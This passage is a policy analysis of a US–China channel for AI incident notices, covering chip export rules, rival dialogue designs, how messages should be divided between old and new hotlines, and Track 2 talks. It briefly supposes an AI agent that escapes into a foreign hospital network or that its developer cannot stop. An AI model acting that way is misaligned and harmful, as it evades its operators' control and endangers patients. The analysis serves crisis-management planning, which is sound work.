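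Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead in AI "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks. However, Chan thought an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right about Trump, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could make Trump less willing to talk, even though accidents would be just as dangerous and probably more evenly shared between the two countries.

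### The chip rules of 16 November

Chinese experts had suggested two ways to protect the dialogue from the dispute over chips. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings could improve the atmosphere. In September, Xiao advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US government followed Sun's suggestion but not Xiao's.

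On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. This mattered to Beijing because rented overseas data centres were expected to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to an earlier forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The institute expected smuggled chips to supply another 7%.

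The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, Bessent's department, was therefore preparing chip restrictions at about the time he was promoting the AI channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that the State Department helped draft the rule.

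China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry said they violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures if the United States went ahead. Xi still received Trump at the airport, met him as planned and asked for more communication on AI.

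On 24 November, China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. China could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, but could still act later. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension already and might have announced it early to send Trump a message.

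Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent supporter of selling advanced chips to China.

In May 2014, Beijing suspended the cyber working group about an hour after the American indictments. In 2026, eight days after a measure that probably harmed Chinese interests far more, it had not publicly suspended anything connected with AI. This is modest evidence that a dispute over chips need not immediately stop the dialogue.

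China may have kept the talks going for reasons unrelated to how well the channel is protected. Breaking them off would have put little pressure on Trump, because the channel did not yet work and he had shown limited interest in new rules for AI. Minerals gave China much better leverage. Xi also had a domestic reason to keep relations calm, as he was preparing for a major party congress in 2027.

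The channel's link to trade could help or hurt it. When China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, it did not include trade talks. If Beijing values those talks too much to give them up, it may also be less likely to suspend an AI dialogue run by the same officials. But those officials also have more opportunities to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or minerals, regardless of what they agreed to exclude in September.

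The trade truce gives them an early occasion to do so. Trump and Xi extended it only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent and He Lifeng could be negotiating another extension while their teams are still deciding what an AI incident is. Neither government is on record as having sent a notice, so the events of November don't show whether a Chinese or American duty officer would answer one during a trade dispute.

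## Dividing messages between old and new channels

Officials in Washington and Beijing with an urgent message about AI will be able to send it through the channel agreed in September, the existing presidential telephone or the Defense Telephone Link, so the two sides need to settle in advance which one to use. American and Chinese specialists published several designs in 2026, most of them before the September summit. They differ on how much to build and on whether the talks should ever aim to limit AI development.

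### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

Godek and Elmgren proposed the clearest mixed design in September 2026, shortly before officials met. Their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue would have four functions:

1. developing shared definitions, and a scheme for classifying AI risks and incidents
2. exchanging information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
3. establishing procedures for incident notification
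4. consulting after an incident and reviewing it

Only the third function concerns urgent messages, and even there, participants in the dialogue would only write the procedures. The other functions would make those procedures usable. In the hospital case, A's duty officer would know from the definitions that an agent loose in a foreign network counts as an incident. The review could later cover why the company noticed so late.

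A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups. The format comes from the MMCA, but appointed representatives would lead it, as they led the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the cabinet-level talks under Obama. The subgroups would cover military and non-military matters and include technical officials, cybersecurity representatives and people from industry. The MMCA never needed industry because the two militaries operate the ships and aircraft they discuss, but in the hospital case a company has most of the facts.

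Godek and Elmgren propose introducing the dialogue in phases. Definitions would naturally come early, since a procedure needs defined terms, but a full classification could take years. The two sides could start sending notices sooner if they first agreed on two or three obvious cases, such as an AI agent that its developer cannot stop.

The MMCA is a debatable model. Doshi (2020) argued in *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations* that it is substantially weaker than the US–Soviet mechanism it imitates, partly because it is less binding. Godek and Elmgren want to reproduce the MMCA's durability, but its record of meetings is little evidence of whether anyone would answer an urgent message.

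For military AI in the physical world, such as a drone, Godek and Elmgren would adapt three existing defence channels: the MMCA, the Defense Telephone Link and the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. Military incidents that are not physical are harder to assign to a channel. American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) warned that AI might disrupt nuclear command or start a military cyberattack. Either government might then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Civilian officials might be able to explain the software but could not speak for the armed forces, so a message about such an incident should probably go through a civilian and a military channel at once.

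An earlier proposal by Elmgren and Koh suggests who might staff the new line. The US State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office. China's foreign ministry could work with the internet regulator, or the regulator could lead. Elmgren and Koh compare this arrangement to the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where a State Department director has a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre could take its deputy from CAISI instead.

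Some prefer civilian agencies because political shocks may disrupt military contacts more easily. If they are right, adapting the defence channels puts messages about military AI on the lines that Beijing is most likely to leave unanswered. This problem has no good solution, because a civilian official can't credibly tell a Chinese general what an American drone has orders to do.

### How far the other designs go

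| Design | Urgent messages | Regular exchange | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren | Notification procedures; adapted defence channels for physical military AI | Coordinating group and subgroups | Not among the four functions |
| Center for American Progress | "AI red phone" | Working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety groups | A central aim |
| Singer, for Carnegie | No line proposed | Methods of testing for extreme risks | No grand bargain |
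| MacCarthy and Schonander, for Brookings | Perhaps a promise to make contact between meetings | Technical experts comparing practices | Possibly later, once trust has grown |
| Kimmel, for ChinaTalk | No line proposed | Working group on one or two subjects | Treaties unlikely soon |
| Xiao | Emergency contact points in the relevant agencies | Joint technical working group | Voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities |

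The most ambitious proposal is the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). "Pacing" means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that methods of controlling it can keep up. The think tank wanted the September talks to produce a red phone and a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down. It took that phrase from a post by Chinese state television, which had asked Washington to separate real threats from technological competition. The think tank also wanted both countries to publish their research on controlling AI.

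One of its smaller suggestions, which would fit any of these designs, is for American officials to brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. This would let both sides practise on a real incident after the urgency had passed, and see what information a notice would have needed.

Having one group negotiate both the red phone and pacing is riskier. On 8 September Bessent had already rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause." A deadlock over pacing could delay the phone, much as plans for general disarmament delayed the first hotline.

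*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, objects to limits altogether. It warns that productive talks can drift into binding constraints that hurt whichever side honours them, citing two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction after the other powers had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history while other countries complied. R Street thinks limits on AI would be at least as hard to verify, because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

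This is a serious objection to pacing, since a government could hide a training run more easily than a battleship. It is a much weaker objection to an incident channel, and R Street itself lists crisis management channels among the goals it would accept. But a duty to notify can also put the more honest side at a disadvantage. If one side reported all its accidents and the other reported only those it could not hide, the second would learn more about the first's failures than it revealed about its own.

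The imbalance should be small for incidents like the hospital intrusion, because the victim would probably find out anyway and could then complain that it had not been notified. But a failure to give advance notice of a training run would leave no trace in the other country. Negotiators who share R Street's worry could therefore make incident notices mandatory and leave notices of training runs voluntary.

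MacCarthy and Schonander rule out negotiation, so neither side has a promised concession to withdraw when relations get worse. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government shares what it has learned and adopts safety measures for its own reasons, without making them conditional on the other's. They consider even Paul Triolo's suggestion of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for the next phase.

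Parallel action works well for testing methods, because a better test is useful to one government whether or not the other adopts it. It doesn't work for urgent messages, because the two governments have to arrange together for whoever receives a notice to recognise its form and know where to send it.

The designs also differ on what to discuss first. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible subjects from 1 to 5, once for the chance of meaningful progress and once for importance. Seven of the experts were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track 2 talks. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other six experts were more optimistic about nearly every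 subject.

The best combined scores went to nuclear risk, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and the danger of AI helping people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Kimmel recruited the 13 respondents through personal contacts and referrals, so small differences in the scores mean little. The gap between the officials and the other respondents is more interesting, because the officials had watched earlier talks with China fail, while the others may have better understood how much the technology had changed since.

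Asia Society expects a layered arrangement, close to a mixed system, to emerge after at least one or two years. It would have technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight from diplomats and security officials, and narrow confidence-building measures. Asia Society also warns that endorsement by leaders without capable agencies under them produces "a channel rather than a process".

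### Which message goes where

| Message | First line | Backup | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of a civilian AI incident | New AI channel | Leaders' line or embassies | The reader has to understand software and reach technicians |
| Reassurance about a military system | Defense Telephone Link | Leaders' line | The sender commands the system, and the receiver may be about to respond with force |
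| Advance notice of a military test | Existing notification arrangement | Embassies | The two militaries already have a procedure for planned activities |
| Advance notice of a civilian training run | New AI channel, marked as routine | The dialogue | A company supplies the facts, and days usually remain |
| Exchange on testing methods | Technical subgroup of the dialogue | Track 2 | Nothing is urgent, and the subject needs discussion |

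With Russia, the risk reduction centres could carry most of the first four. They already have staff and a communications link, so the two governments would mainly need new forms and a list of civilian offices to receive them.

The table sorts messages by who knows the facts and who has to act on them. Sorting by seriousness would work less well, because the people sending the first message often don't know how serious the incident is. Seriousness should determine whether leaders are also told. If patients were dying in B, the technical notice would still go over the AI channel, and A's president might also call.

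Militaries could give each other some reassurance about their systems without using the hotlines. In a March 2024 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended amending existing US–China agreements to cover uncrewed craft and adopting standard signals for these craft, including one to show that their operators had lost control. A nearby ship could read such a signal at once, without waiting for a call on the Defense Telephone Link to be approved. CNAS thought the United States could adopt these measures alone if China refused, though a signal that China had not agreed to recognise would be less convincing.

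### Rules for using both

When a government uses several channels, it can send contradictory messages. A's AI desk might tell B's internet regulator that an AI agent escaped by accident, while one of A's generals, asked about the same event on the military line, says he knows of no accident. Both would be speaking honestly, but B could conclude that one was lying.

In their public statements, the two governments did not explain what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. A few rules could prevent most of the resulting confusion.

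The sender should have a default line for each kind of message and use the AI channel when in doubt. If no named officer confirms receipt within a fixed time, say 30 minutes, the sender should repeat the same text on the backup line. The receiving officials should be free to answer on either line, so that the sender doesn't mistake silence on one line for a refusal.

Each incident also needs one number and one office to write the messages. In the hospital case, A's AI desk might issue "incident 7, message 1", stating what it knows, what it suspects and what it has not checked. Any American official asked about the incident would read out that message or promise an answer from the desk. When the company's engineers discover that the agent entered two hospitals, the desk would issue message 2 and state which part of message 1 it replaces. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical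 facts and exclude arguments about blame, which should also reduce contradictions.

Finally, every notice should list the other offices that have received it. B's regulator could then tell the health ministry and the military that they are all discussing the same incident. The receiving desk should be required to forward notices to a fixed list of offices within minutes. Forwarding matters especially in Beijing, where conflicting reports confused the leadership in 2001. The sender can't force the desk to forward notices, but an exercise would show whether it does.

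### When a second line helps

A warning that needs a reply succeeds only if the line delivers it and the other government answers in time and believes it. To use invented figures, suppose an old line delivers a message with probability 0.9. If the message arrives, the other government answers in time with probability 0.4, and if it does, it believes the message with probability 0.6. Suppose also that a new AI line is less likely to deliver the message but more likely to get an answer.

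Old line: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22

New line: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

Used alone, the old line succeeds about 22% of the time and the new line 21%. If their failures are independent, a sender who uses both has about a 38% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.784 × 0.79). But if the new line fails whenever the old one does, adding it doesn't help, and the chance stays at 22%.

Between these extremes, the result depends on which causes of failure the lines share. In the middle rows below, a message on the new line gets an answer whenever one on the old line would, and sometimes when one on the old line would not. In the third row, anyone who would believe the message on the new line would also believe it on the old one.

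| What the two lines have in common | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% |
| The decision to answer | 35% |
| The decision to answer and the judgement about whether to believe | 30% |
| Every failure of the old line | 22% |

A government whose leadership decides every reply is close to the bottom of this table. The new line's higher chance of an answer, 0.6 against 0.4, assumes that its staff may sometimes reply before the leadership has decided. Without that permission, its chance would also fall to 0.4, with replies possible on exactly the same occasions as on the old line. If the same leaders also judged whether to believe the message, the two lines together would succeed only 23% of the time. More lines could never raise this above 24%, because they would improve only delivery, which already worked nine times in ten.

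For messages to China, a second line adds little as a backup route to the same decision-makers. It could be much more useful if the Chinese leadership gave its staff standing permission to answer technical questions. But Beijing might withdraw that permission if it suspended contact over Taiwan, which would make the two lines more likely to fail together.

Two badly coordinated lines could be worse than one. Suppose the leadership decides every reply, and contradictory messages reduce the chance that a message is believed to 50% on both lines. Together, the lines would succeed 19% of the time, less often than the old line alone.

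A warning is more likely to succeed if B can act on it without replying, as with a list of servers to block. If B is just as likely to believe such a warning without replying, the old line alone succeeds 54% of the time, more than twice the rate for messages that need a reply. That gain is larger than the gain from adding a second line in any row of the table. A's first message should therefore contain whatever B needs to act alone, and A can ask its questions afterwards.

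### Testing methods and Track 2

Technical exchange can't deliver a warning, but it may make one easier to believe, because the engineers who read it would already know how the other side tests its models. Singer points out that tests of AI models are still immature and mostly unstandardised in both countries, and that models change after release. He suggests the two sides compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem.

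There is some common ground to start from. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's. In April 2024, another CNAS (2024) publication judged that sharing testing standards and procedures would be useful for safety and politically achievable. It advised officials to move quickly past export controls and human rights to subjects where their interests matched.

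Xiao's joint technical working group would meet regularly and cover testing before release, incident reporting and the classification of risks. It would give duty officers much of what they need, including a common vocabulary and the names of people to call. Some of the best-qualified Americans might be unable to say much there because their work is classified. According to Asia Society, the Energy Department and its nuclear security agency are the only parts of the US government to have regularly run classified tests of advanced models. Since April 2024 they have been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment.

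Track 2 participants can talk more freely than officials, and they have been meeting for longer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, part of a publication by members of both delegations. Tech Policy Press credits these meetings with helping to prepare the official talks in Geneva. If so, the meetings helped bring the two governments together but did not keep chips out of the official talks.

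The most useful lesson for incident messages may come from another set of unofficial talks. An official told DefenseScoop (2024) that participants discussed AI accidents that destroy equipment or kill someone in the other side's military. The victim would normally assume the act was intentional, and the responsible military could not prove otherwise unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had expected to discuss broad principles. This is only an American account of what the Chinese learned, but the point applies equally to both militaries.

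An article in China-US Focus questions the value of an AI hotline because earlier US–China crisis lines have worked badly. It describes Track 2 dialogues as more promising, especially past sessions that simulated AI-related conflicts. Such a simulation could cheaply test the rules for using old and new channels together, for example by giving one team two contradictory messages about the same incident. But a retired general playing an official may answer a simulated call much sooner than the Chinese leadership would answer a real one.

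Another weakness is the mix of participants. A separate China-US Focus article notes that most people in recent Track 2 talks on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals. They can help design the rules for a notice, but judging an agent's logs requires engineers. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* recommends choosing people who will engage constructively and considering participants from other countries. It also suggests sharing technical findings that some participants may not know, which would be easier if more researchers attended.

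China and the West hold many unofficial AI dialogues (Kimmel cites a count of 12), but these lack a dependable way to get their conclusions to the officials who write the procedures. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe their unofficial visits to Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit as groundwork for official talks on loss of control. Both men had worked on AI or technology policy in the US government, which probably made it easier to pass on what they heard, but younger researchers seldom have such contacts in government.

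Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* supports unofficial Track 2 talks but calls direct government engagement irreplaceable. This is true for an incident channel, since only a government can order its duty officer to reply. The unofficial talks also depend on governments. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet and need to know that joining a technical discussion won't make later travel harder. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries, which the two governments could make easier without agreeing on anything else about AI.
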